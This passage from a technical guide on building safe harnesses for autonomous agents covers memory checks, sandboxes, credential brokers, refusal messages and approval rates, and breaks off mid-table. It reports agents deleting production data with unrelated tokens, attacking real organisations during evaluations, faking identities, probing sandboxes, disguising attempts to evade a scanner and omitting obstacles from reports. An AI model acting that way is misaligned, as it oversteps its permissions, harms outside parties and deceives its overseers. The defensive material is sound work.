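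Checking every combination of entries before storage is impractical, since a memory with 1,000 entries contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. At retrieval, the harness has a specific task and perhaps six entries, which form only 15 pairs, and it can check them all at once. Because the task is known, this check may also catch a dormant entry, whose harm depends on the task. The severance promise shows that accurate entries need the check too, since each original email was correct.

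Al-Tawaha and colleagues built such a check. It compares the people and details in a request with those in the retrieved entries. It caught 97.0% of violations on the medical stream and 98.4% on the university stream before the model answered. Judging by its other scores, about half of its warnings on the medical stream and 60% on the university stream were false alarms. A false alarm does little harm if the agent can answer without memory, but it is more disruptive if work stops until a person responds.

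### Rules for writing and reusing entries

Lam and colleagues propose Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM), which combines several protections. It rejects any new entry that contradicts a protected set of core facts. At retrieval, it filters out entries that have no trusted source, are too old or belong to someone else. It also keeps the original observations in a log that the system can add to but not change. Lam and colleagues report no experiments on SSGM, and they acknowledge that its checks would slow the agent down and could reject correct updates, such as a user's new address. Experiments on other systems give some idea of how much each protection helps.

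Recording the source of each entry takes little storage and makes it possible to find everything that came from a bad document. The harness has to act on this information, for example by refusing to store a permission that comes from a web page, because a source label alone has little effect on the model. In Kwon's tests, an invented reference to a "system of record" changed nothing, and four of the five models treated a claim attributed to a user almost exactly like one with no source.

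Telling the model to be careful about sources gives mixed results. Cerruti and colleagues instructed the model that maintained the memory to record only permissions from an authorised approver. Unauthorised actions fell from 45.9% to 11.8% in finance but rose from 10.5% to 20.4% in cybersecurity, where agents also carried out fewer legitimate requests. Srivastava and He suggest, but didn't test, a stronger method in which the agent cryptographically signs each record after a successful task and ignores unsigned ones. Signatures would keep out records from a stranger's document, but the agent would also sign a bad workaround of its own if the task appeared to succeed.

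Expiry dates help with passwords, addresses and temporary workarounds. SSGM instead gives each entry a weight that falls with the time t since the system last retrieved it:

**weight = exp(−(t/η)^κ)**

Here η sets how quickly entries fade and κ sets the shape of the curve. With η = 30 days, κ = 1 and a minimum weight of 0.5, an unused entry expires after about 21 days. But if the hotfix agent uses the note about strict checks once a week, the note's weight never falls below 0.79, so the errors the agent relies on most often last longest. It is safer to count from the date when someone last confirmed the entry, although some correct entries will then expire and the agent will have to confirm them again. Whichever date is used, a change can still make an entry wrong before it expires, as in the scenarios of Chao and colleagues.

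Separate stores for each user and task prevent one customer's details from appearing in another's email, but they also stop the agent from applying a lesson from one customer's job to the next. Keeping general procedures in a shared store, with names and account details removed, can reduce this loss. The evidence for separation is indirect. Designs with narrow retrieval had fewer violations in Al-Tawaha and colleagues' tests, but those designs selected entries by age rather than by owner. Lam and colleagues predict that restricting access would reduce leaks without harming performance, but they did not test this.

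The harness can also delay an entry until the step that produced it is complete. In *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent first writes each entry as a draft. The draft becomes an established entry only after the software checks its evidence and dates, whether it conflicts with other entries, and whether anyone has withdrawn the information it came from. While a draft is waiting for these checks, the software blocks actions that can't be undone. For example, an agent that has drafted "order 841 qualifies for a refund" can't issue the refund until the draft passes. If someone later withdraws the entry, the software also withdraws or quarantines whatever the agent derived from it.

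Li and colleagues tested MemTX on 60 traps, and added 30 ordinary tasks so that a system that blocked everything would score badly. MemTX beat all eight alternatives with four of the five models and tied with the best alternative on the fifth, which was the strongest model. It was the only method that led to no harmful actions with any model. However, they wrote the test cases around the failures that MemTX addresses, and the tests with real models used only the weaker form of its check on actions. The software also can't repair an entry if nobody recorded its source.

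For the hotfix, the rule would stop the agent from storing "all three customers billed" before the harness has three receipts. The agent may lose useful information if it crashes while a draft is waiting for confirmation. Some useful observations are never confirmed, such as a suspicion that a server is slow. The harness can store these as suspicions, in their original wording, and prevent the agent from using them to justify a charge or a deployment.

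Review before reuse suits procedures best, because they are usually few and each can affect many runs. The engineer could review a new procedure as she would a code change. Asking the model to be suspicious works less well. In a test where mem0 had stored the false claim about Alice, Kwon marked the entry as unverified, and wrong approvals fell from 72% of requests to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. An explicit instruction not to trust memory made all five models refer every request to a person, even when the entry was correct. When three of the models could also consult a staff directory, they made no wrong decisions and referred no requests. The directory was always right in this test, but a real one may not be.

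### Restoring an earlier memory

If a bad entry gets through, the engineer needs to remove it and everything that depends on it. This can work well once she knows which entries are responsible. When Gao and colleagues removed the poisoned entries from the model's input, between 89% and 96% of the corrupted answers became correct. If she doesn't know, she can restore a copy saved before the problem, but she loses every useful entry added since then.

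When undoing a change, it is better to restore the whole memory than a single entry. *MemTxn* (2026) describes how undoing one entry can leave old and new state mixed together, for example when a summary still reflects the deleted fact. It saves the complete state before a change and restores that state to undo it.

If the system keeps a log of original observations, it can make a less drastic repair by rebuilding its memory from the log. Lam and colleagues argue for doing this regularly. If each rewrite of the memory adds at most ε of error, T rewrites can add up to Tε. Rebuilding after every N rewrites limits the total to about Nε, plus any error that the rebuild leaves behind. Ignoring that remaining error, rebuilding after every ten rewrites makes the limit 30 times lower over 300 rewrites.

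Cerruti and colleagues found that unauthorised actions fell from 27.7% to 4.3% when the model rebuilt its memory from the full history after every three updates. Agents also carried out slightly more legitimate requests, but the model that maintained the memory had to read up to three times as much text. In a small follow-up test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% right after a rebuild that followed the misleading messages, but 48.1% after two more updates. A single rewrite of the memory can therefore add a large error, so the harness should rebuild just before a consequential action as well as on a schedule. A rebuild also can't correct for an attacker's text in the log unless someone removes that text first.

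### Looking things up instead

The agent doesn't need to remember information that it can reread using few tokens. Chu compared the total token use of memory and rereading, including the tokens needed to build a memory and repair it after a document changes. With short patient records, every memory system used at least twice as many tokens as rereading all the documents. With records of about 10,000 tokens, memory used fewer total tokens than rereading everything after two to 14 uses, but rereading only the relevant documents still used the fewest. Chu used two small models and one kind of data, so the number of uses before memory saves tokens will differ for other models and data.

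For the hotfix, the agent can look up addresses, receipts and the current build each night. It then needs to store much less, and the harness can require a source and a limit for each entry:

| Content | Source | When it stops applying |
|---|---|---|
| The charge to customer 2 had no confirmed outcome at 6:00 | Record of side effects | When that record shows an outcome |
| Staging tests failed at 1:10 while a test server was down | Test and server logs | After the next full test run |
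| The agent reran the tests with strict checks off; nobody has approved this as a procedure | Command log | After the engineer reviews it |

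## Setting the execution boundary

If the hotfix agent acts on a false note from its memory, such as an attacker's server address, the harm depends on what the agent can reach. If it can connect only to the company's own servers, the deployment fails and the attacker gets nothing.

That network limit wouldn't stop the agent from deleting the wrong folder or billing the wrong amount, so the execution boundary needs several kinds of limit.

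| What to limit | Limit for the hotfix | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Write only to the code folder, and read nothing that contains passwords | The agent breaks code it may edit |
| Processes | Cap their memory, and stop them all when the run ends | A test server keeps serving an old build during the run |
| Network | Connect only to listed servers | The agent sends a harmful request to a listed server |
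| Credentials | Only those the job needs, with the fewest permissions | The agent misuses a permission it needs |
| Spending | Three charges at the invoiced amounts, and a cap on model use | The agent bills correctly for a broken build |
| Time | Ten minutes per command, and no new side effects after 5:30 | A charge sent before the limit takes effect after it |

Each limit also has to cover every program the agent starts. If the harness blocks the file-editing tool from a folder of passwords but lets the agent run any shell command, the agent can print the passwords with one command.

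### Four ways to isolate an agent's programs

Programs access files, networks and devices by making requests, called *system calls*, to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. Isolation methods differ mainly in how much of the computer's own kernel the agent's programs can reach.

| Method | How it isolates | What the agent still shares with the computer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | The kernel refuses requests for forbidden files and networks | The kernel, and every file the rules don't forbid | Almost none |
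| Container | Programs get their own view of files, processes and networks | The kernel | A short start-up, and a software image to maintain |
| gVisor-style kernel | A second kernel, running as an ordinary program, handles most system calls | A small part of the kernel | Slower system calls, and some programs don't work |
| Small virtual machine | Programs run on their own kernel and simulated hardware | The physical hardware and the software that simulates it | More memory, and a processor that supports virtual machines |

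With the first two methods, a single kernel flaw could give the agent access to the rest of the computer. That may be acceptable for an agent that runs only its company's code, but an agent that downloads and runs strangers' code needs one of the other two. Google's gVisor suits programs that mostly calculate, but it is slower for software builds, which open thousands of small files. Small virtual machines used to be slow to start, but AWS's Firecracker can start one in about an eighth of a second.

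Claude Code and Codex use operating-system restrictions when they run on a programmer's own computer. In the versions that Anthropic and OpenAI documented in late 2025, both used Seatbelt on macOS. On Linux, Claude Code used bubblewrap, and Codex used two kernel features, Landlock and seccomp. Codex blocked network access for commands unless the user allowed it. Once the user turned on its sandbox, Claude Code sent traffic through a *proxy*, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests, and the proxy allowed only approved domains.

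By default, both sandboxes let commands write only to the working folder and a few other places, but read most of the computer. This protects files from damage but doesn't stop a command from reading passwords stored in them. A virtual machine provides stronger isolation, but if the engineer shares her whole home folder with it so that the agent can find its code, the agent can also read every password stored there.

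### What a sandbox can't contain

If the agent deletes every file inside a virtual machine, the harness can discard the machine and start another. But discarding the machine doesn't reverse a charge the agent sent from inside it. The sandbox worked as configured, because the engineer allowed that connection so the agent could do its job.

Once the boundary lets a call through, what the call can do depends on the *credential* sent with it. A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a service that the caller may act. The service accepts any request the credential permits, whether it came from an agent, a person or a script. Isolating an agent in its own virtual machine protects the engineer's laptop, but if she then gives the agent an administrator's token, her company's data is still exposed.

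### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an agent took nine seconds to erase a database belonging to PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent was the code editor Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and the database ran on the cloud host Railway. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described how it happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

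1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found that a credential didn't match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a *volume*, the storage where a database keeps its files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do so, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent one request to Railway's API, the interface that programs use, and Railway deleted the volume. The volume held the production data.

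In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirmed the main events on Railway's behalf but disagreed with Crane about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens can't be limited and that each one effectively gives full control. Abdelwahab replied that Railway does offer narrower tokens, for a single workspace, project or environment, and that Crane's token had the widest scope available. He conceded that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

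Both have a point. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists are limited in where they work, but he doesn't describe any that allow domain changes and forbid deletions. The only finer permissions he mentions are for outside apps that act for a user. A token limited to staging should have failed on a production volume, but one for changing production domains might still have been able to delete the production database.

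Railway's API also lacked the website's 48-hour period for recovering deleted volumes, and deleted them immediately. An employee explained this difference to another customer, who had lost a volume in April, in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that the API now has the same 48-hour delay, and gave an agent's deletion of a production database as the reason.

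Crane's customers spent a Saturday without three months of reservations while people arrived to collect cars. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data.

Several limits could each have prevented the loss:

- A file rule that hid the token from the agent.
- A network rule that kept staging work away from Railway's API.
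- A token without permission to delete production volumes.

The only limit that applied was a written one. Crane says that Cursor's instructions and his own project rules barred the agent from running destructive commands unless a user asked for them. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Like the Replit agent's account of its panic, this is weak evidence of the real cause. If the account is accurate, though, a more careful rule about production might not have helped, because the agent didn't know it was acting on production.

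### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, an outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud. The Financial Times reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and began when engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. According to Reuters, the newspaper's sources said Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon blamed the outage on user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused it. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The outage affected one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon also rejected the Financial Times' claim that a second incident had affected AWS.

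The two accounts conflict less than Amazon's reply suggests. Amazon did not address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. If Kiro did, it made a bad choice, and the engineer's permissions let it act on that choice. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage. But people often hold permissions they rarely use, and an agent that works under a person's account inherits all of them but not the person's knowledge of which ones are dangerous. The hotfix agent should have its own account, with permissions chosen for this job.

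Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for production access. This fits its diagnosis, since the permissions needed fixing whether or not Kiro's judgment also needed fixing.

### Credentials held outside the sandbox

An agent can't misuse a token that it can't read or obtain. Engineers can keep credentials in a *broker*, a small program outside the sandbox that makes calls on the agent's behalf. For a charge, it works like this:

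1. The agent asks the broker to charge customer 2. The request contains no credential.
2. The broker compares the request with the harness's list of intended actions and checks the amount.
3. The broker adds the credential and the stored idempotency key, and sends the charge to the payment service.
4. The broker records the result and returns it to the agent without the credential.

Anthropic used a similar design for the web version of Claude Code in 2025. The real credential for the user's code repository stayed outside the sandbox, and the agent inside had a substitute that worked only with Anthropic's proxy. The proxy attached the real credential only after checking that the agent was sending code to the permitted branch.

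A broker is useful only if the agent can't go around it. The network rules therefore have to block direct connections to the payment service, and the agent must not have access to any other copy of the credential. A broker would not have helped PocketOS while the domain token was still in a file the agent could read.

Credentials should also expire soon after the agent needs them. A short lifetime helps most with forgotten tokens like Crane's, which was still valid. It helps much less while a token is in use, when narrow permissions matter more. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so an agent holding a valid fifteen-minute token could have done the same damage.

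For the hotfix, the engineer could set these permissions:

| Action | What the credential or broker permits | When |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy to staging | Any build from this job, to staging only | All night |
| Deploy to production | The one build that passed its tests | For 30 minutes after the tests pass |
| Charge customers | Three listed invoices, each for its exact amount | Until each charge has a known outcome |
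| Email customers | One message to each of three addresses | After that customer's charge succeeds |
| Post the announcement | One post | After an hour in production without errors |
| Edit the customer database | Nothing | Never |

Few services offer credentials this narrow. A payment service may let the engineer create a key that can make charges but not issue refunds, yet offer no way to restrict the key to three invoices. The broker has to enforce the remaining limits, which makes it as sensitive as the credentials it holds. If the broker has a bug, or if the agent can edit its list of permitted actions, those limits no longer hold.

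Railway now offers a version of this approach. Abdelwahab describes a Model Context Protocol server that uses short-lived tokens, leaves none on the user's disk and works only with the projects the user selects. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong thing, so his claim that the server's fixed set of tools makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue" goes too far. An agent that mistakes production for staging may select the wrong environment from a menu, just as it might in a command.

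Short credential lifetimes can also hinder recovery. Suppose the second customer's charge times out at 2:00, the payment credential expires at 3:00, and the engineer investigates at 8:00. The harness needs a new credential to resend the stored request, but it must keep the original idempotency key. The broker should be able to renew access for an unfinished action without permitting new ones. The engineer should check beforehand that the payment service still recognises the key when sent with a different credential.

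### Spending and time limits that leave room to finish

An overall spending limit can still allow duplicate charges. Suppose each of the three customers owes $50 and the engineer sets a limit of $150. The agent could charge customer 2 three times without exceeding it. A limit of $50 per invoice would block the second charge. As in recovery from a failed job, the broker should count a charge with an unknown outcome as spent, but it should not count a retry with the same idempotency key as a new charge.

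Model use and rented servers need their own limits, because an agent can spend a lot on either without making a charge. A rented server also keeps costing money after the run ends unless something shuts it down.

A hard stop can leave a charge unrecorded, so two limits are safer than one. At the first, the harness blocks new side effects but still allows read-backs, repeats with stored keys and updates to its records. At the second, it stops the run. With a model budget of $20, the first limit could be $17. For an overnight run that must end at 6:00, it could be 5:30, which leaves half an hour to settle anything unresolved.

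### Tests that had internet access by mistake

AI companies test whether their models can carry out cyberattacks, often with an exercise called *capture the flag*, in which an agent must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, which runs such tests for several AI developers, had some environments with internet access that were meant to have none, and agents attacked real organisations.

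OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own runs in July 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) identifies six runs that affected three organisations, the earliest in April. In the most serious incident, which involved four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company's database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later Anthropic assessment counted a fourth incident, also in one of Irregular's environments.

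Other developers had similar cases. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave one of its models internet access, and that the model then exploited a flaw in an outside service. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) notes that Meta hasn't confirmed a report that the model also changed the company's internal systems. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini reached three companies in May. OpenAI said the same misconfiguration had given its models internet access too.

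The first mistaken assumption was that the network was closed. Anthropic attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about the open connection. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that such tests typically have internet access. If so, each side could have believed that the other had restricted network access.

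The second was that the practice target existed only inside the test. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers chose a fictional company name that matched a real web domain, which their check missed. Meta's target also shared its name with a real company's website, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An agent that couldn't reach the practice company could therefore find a real one with the same name.

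The instructions made both mistakes worse. Anthropic had wrongly told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, which gave them a reason to treat the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package would be a real attack if the internet were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that its target was real and continued anyway. An unreleased research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, and Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports Google's claim that Gemini did the same in all three cases.

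Anthropic suggests that newer models may respond better, but warns that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish this. Even the models that stopped had entered a real organisation's systems before they recognised their mistake, so that recognition could not serve as a boundary.

Irregular and Anthropic also disagree about how far the problem extended. Irregular traces the public disclosures to a single test scenario, while Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different one. The Record points out that Irregular gave no total count of incidents. Without one, outsiders cannot tell how common such failures were.

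Reading logs would have been a poor way to find the open connection. Attacks occurred in only six of 141,006 runs, so a reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of them. Irregular adds that the attacks usually came hundreds of turns into a run, and that its logs are full of suspicious activity by design. It would have been much easier to run a script inside the environment before each run that tried to connect to an outside address, which would have revealed the open connection at once.

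### The UK institute's 122 runs

*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models in July 2026. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and it had switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. Most were part of one Mythos 5 agent's attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent created false identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

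No agent broke out of its sandbox or tried to. The virtual machines protected AISI's own systems throughout, but the agents acted on outsiders through an internet connection that AISI had allowed. AISI had assumed that agents would use the connection only to fetch tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and says it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough.

The open connection also linked runs that AISI had meant to keep separate. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left there. Separate virtual machines don't isolate runs that can all write to the same website.

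Some of the task instructions contained an error that made the intended route look impossible, which may have pushed agents towards other methods. AISI notes that this can't be the whole explanation, since some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. It is also unsure when the agents understood that they were acting on the real world. The rate of ten runs in 122 comes from a hard hacking exercise with filters off, and a software agent doing routine work would probably behave this way far less often.

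AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It now plans to monitor such exercises as they run, and to require a reason for internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

### Network access for the hotfix

Like AISI's agents, the hotfix agent needs the internet to download software that its build depends on. A list of permitted domains limits where it can connect, but if the list includes GitHub, the agent can publish there as well as download, because both use the same domain. A proxy can't distinguish the two from the domain name alone, so it would have to decrypt the requests and inspect them.

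The engineer can avoid this by copying the required packages to an internal server before the night begins and making that server read-only for the agent. Some builds will fail at first because of missing packages, which she will have to add. After that, the agent needs to reach only the package server, the build system, staging and the broker, which makes the production deployments and charges and sends the emails and post.

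She should then check these limits from inside the sandbox, using the same account and settings as the agent. Before every job, the harness can run a short script that tries to reach an outside website, connect directly to the payment service, read a dummy password file and write outside the code folder. If any of these attempts succeeds, the harness should not start the agent.

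## Responding when an action is refused

Suppose the hotfix agent notices a typo in customer 3's record and tries to correct it, but the database rejects the edit because the agent lacks permission. The agent receives an error similar to the one it would get if the database were down. Retrying later makes sense during an outage, but after a refusal a retry can succeed only if somebody changes the rule or the boundary has a flaw.

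### How repetition finds rare flaws

If a boundary wrongly allows 0.1% of forbidden attempts, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n forbidden attempts gets through is 1 − 0.999^n.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 2% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

An engineer who tests this boundary 20 times will probably not find the flaw, but an agent that retries every 30 seconds will make 1,000 attempts in a little over eight hours and will probably get through.

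Real attempts are seldom independent. If a rule is fixed in code, an identical request gets the same answer every time, so repeating it only wastes time and money. An agent that learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 possible requests would get through. An agent that picks at random each time has a 39% chance of finding it within 500 attempts and a 63% chance within 1,000. An agent that never repeats a failed request has a 50% chance within 500 attempts and is certain to find it within 1,000. It may need far fewer attempts if the error messages show which requests come close.

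### A model that kept trying

In July 2026, OpenAI described this kind of persistence in an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped when they hit a sandbox restriction and returned to the user. The new model often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest instructions asked for a pull request on GitHub. The sandbox was supposed to block outside access, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness in it, found one and published its results. Earlier models had given up on the pull request. The model could have taken the block as a reason to follow OpenAI's instruction, since both ruled out posting to GitHub.

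OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model, which then disguised its next attempt and told the user it was doing so to avoid the scanner.

OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes:

- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to take fewer unauthorised actions, partly by improving its memory for instructions.
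- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue after a false alarm.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity, but it gives no counts. It cautions that the model didn't always attempt the same misbehaviour in the replay, because its choices vary and the reconstructed environments were imperfect. The before-and-after comparison is therefore approximate.

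The severity ratings are also open to question. One missed action was a command to kill every process that the model was allowed to stop on its machine. It did no damage only because, by luck, it timed out before it ran. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

### The Hugging Face breach and what followed

The breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, was much more serious. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents bypassed the controls isolating an internal cybersecurity test from the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents took part, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test. The agents shared what they learned on an improvised message board, so their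 attempts were not independent. OpenAI had dealt with an outage that the agents caused in early July, but resumed the tests without recognising the wider problem. After the breach, it stopped training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, as Condon reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

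That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred. By then, its own agents had searched for ways out, and it had fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that on 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported further weaknesses found in a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

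California sued OpenAI on 16 November. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. No court has yet tested the allegations.

On the same day, OpenAI signed agreements giving four outside assessors some of the internal access its researchers have. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes this but argues that it is less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. By December, OpenAI was also testing whether its models bypass explicit denials, according to its *How we measure alignment*.

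### Separating "not now" from "not allowed"

The hotfix agent is far less likely to attack anyone, but some of its actions will be refused, and it can respond sensibly only if it can tell refusals from faults. Many systems don't make this easy. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents under security limits like those companies commonly use, without explaining the limits to the agents. A blocked website returned only a "forbidden" code, and other blocked operations failed like ordinary errors.

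Under the strictest limits, agents were blocked at least once in a third of trials. Trials that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 refusals, compared with 1.4 for trials that hit the limit on administrator privileges. Download tools that retry automatically may have caused some of the network refusals.

Agents seldom gave up. The next table covers the 82 tasks that remained solvable under the strictest limits.

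| Outcome | No limits | Strictest limits |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Timeout | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Early stop | 2.4% | 2.7% |

Another seven tasks had no permitted solution, so the best an agent could do was stop and report the problem. On tasks where the limits blocked the standard solution but allowed another, failed trials contained 2.7 times as many refusals as successful trials. Davidovich and colleagues present this as an association, not a cause. A difficult task could cause both the refusals and the failure.

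But persistence was often legitimate. For example, when the limits blocked one way of installing a tool, agents could build it from source code within the rules. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 percentage points across all 89 tasks, but its cost per task rose by 167%. A harness that forbade every alternative after a refusal would have stopped this useful work too.

A good refusal message therefore has to indicate whether the rule forbids the outcome or only the method. The engineer could write these messages for the hotfix:

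| Failed request | Message from the harness | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Charge customer 2 during an outage | Not now: payment service unavailable | Wait, then repeat with the same key |
| Post the announcement after 20 minutes | Not yet: allowed after an hour without errors | Continue with other work |
| Download a package from an outside site | Source not allowed: use the internal package server | Use the named alternative |
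| Correct a customer's record | Not allowed by any route | Report the typo and move on |
| Deploy a build that failed a test | Needs the engineer's decision | Leave the deployment pending |

A refusal message should name the rule that blocked the action and any permitted alternative. It should not explain how the filter recognises violations, because an agent could use those details to reword its request until the filter accepts it. Davidovich and colleagues didn't compare clear messages with bare error codes, so their results don't measure how much clearer messages would help.

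### Limiting refused attempts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working version of these rules. In auto mode, risky tool calls are checked before they run by a *classifier*, in this case a language model that judges whether an action is acceptable. If the classifier blocks a call, the harness returns the reason and tells the agent to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After three consecutive refusals or 20 in total, the harness stops the agent and asks a person, or ends the run if it is unattended.

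Stopping at the first refusal would be safer, but false alarms make that impractical. On a sample of 10,000 real tool calls, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, an overnight run of 200 harmless calls would have a 55% chance of being stopped by a false alarm.

The right limit also depends on how often the boundary fails. With a 0.1% failure rate, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 2%. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to exceed its authority. If attempts were independent at that rate, an agent would get a dangerous action through within three tries 43% of the time. The true figure may be lower because the classifier probably gives similar answers to similar requests, and 52 cases are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. But a three-refusal limit is weak protection for an action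 that nobody can undo, so the broker should enforce the rules on charges in ordinary code.

For the hotfix, the harness can set a stricter limit on outcomes that the engineer has forbidden outright. After one refusal, it pauses the run if the agent attempts the same outcome again, even if the agent words the request differently. Other refusals count towards a higher total limit, and outages count against the ordinary retry budget.

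The count has to be stored outside the agent's checkpoints, or every restart would give the agent a fresh allowance. It should also cover all agents working on the same job, because a thousand agents that each try once are as likely to find the flaw as one agent that tries a thousand times, and more likely if they share what they learn.

Ending the process abruptly could leave the second customer's charge unresolved. So when the agent reaches its limit, the harness should block new side effects but still settle the ones already under way, as it does when a budget runs low.

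### Pausing the run and reviewing the sequence

Detecting a problem has little value if the run continues. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports on the state's complaint about the September incident. The complaint alleges that OpenAI detected the agent's behaviour within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened.

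The hotfix harness should first pause every program and helper agent that the run has started, then call the engineer. If she doesn't answer, the action stays refused, because treating silence as consent would approve the most doubtful actions when nobody is awake to check them.

Some problems are visible only when several steps are looked at together. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent got its token by reading a file, which is ordinary work for a coding agent. But a reviewer who knows a credential has just failed has good reason to stop the agent when it starts looking for a different one. Anthropic found the same pattern in its internal incident log and designed the classifier to block the search itself.

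The reviewer's decisions also depend on what information it receives. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't persuade it that an action is safe, and an attacker's text in a file can't reach it directly. In Anthropic's tests, adding the omitted material made the classifier worse at judging overeager actions. But without that material, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the number of a job it is trying to cancel or made it up.

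The engineer should not rely on the agent to report when its actions are refused. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that both newer models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they reported their work. The harness should log each refusal and what the agent did next, and add the list to the morning report.

### What people catch when they approve actions

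Asking a person before every risky action may not be the safest policy, because people approve almost everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands provides better evidence. Testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. The 1,053 testers were paid professionals, recruited through a research company, who worked in a test environment. They knew they were in a study, but not what it measured. The planted command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The table shows how the testers' decisions overlapped with the classifier's.

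| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
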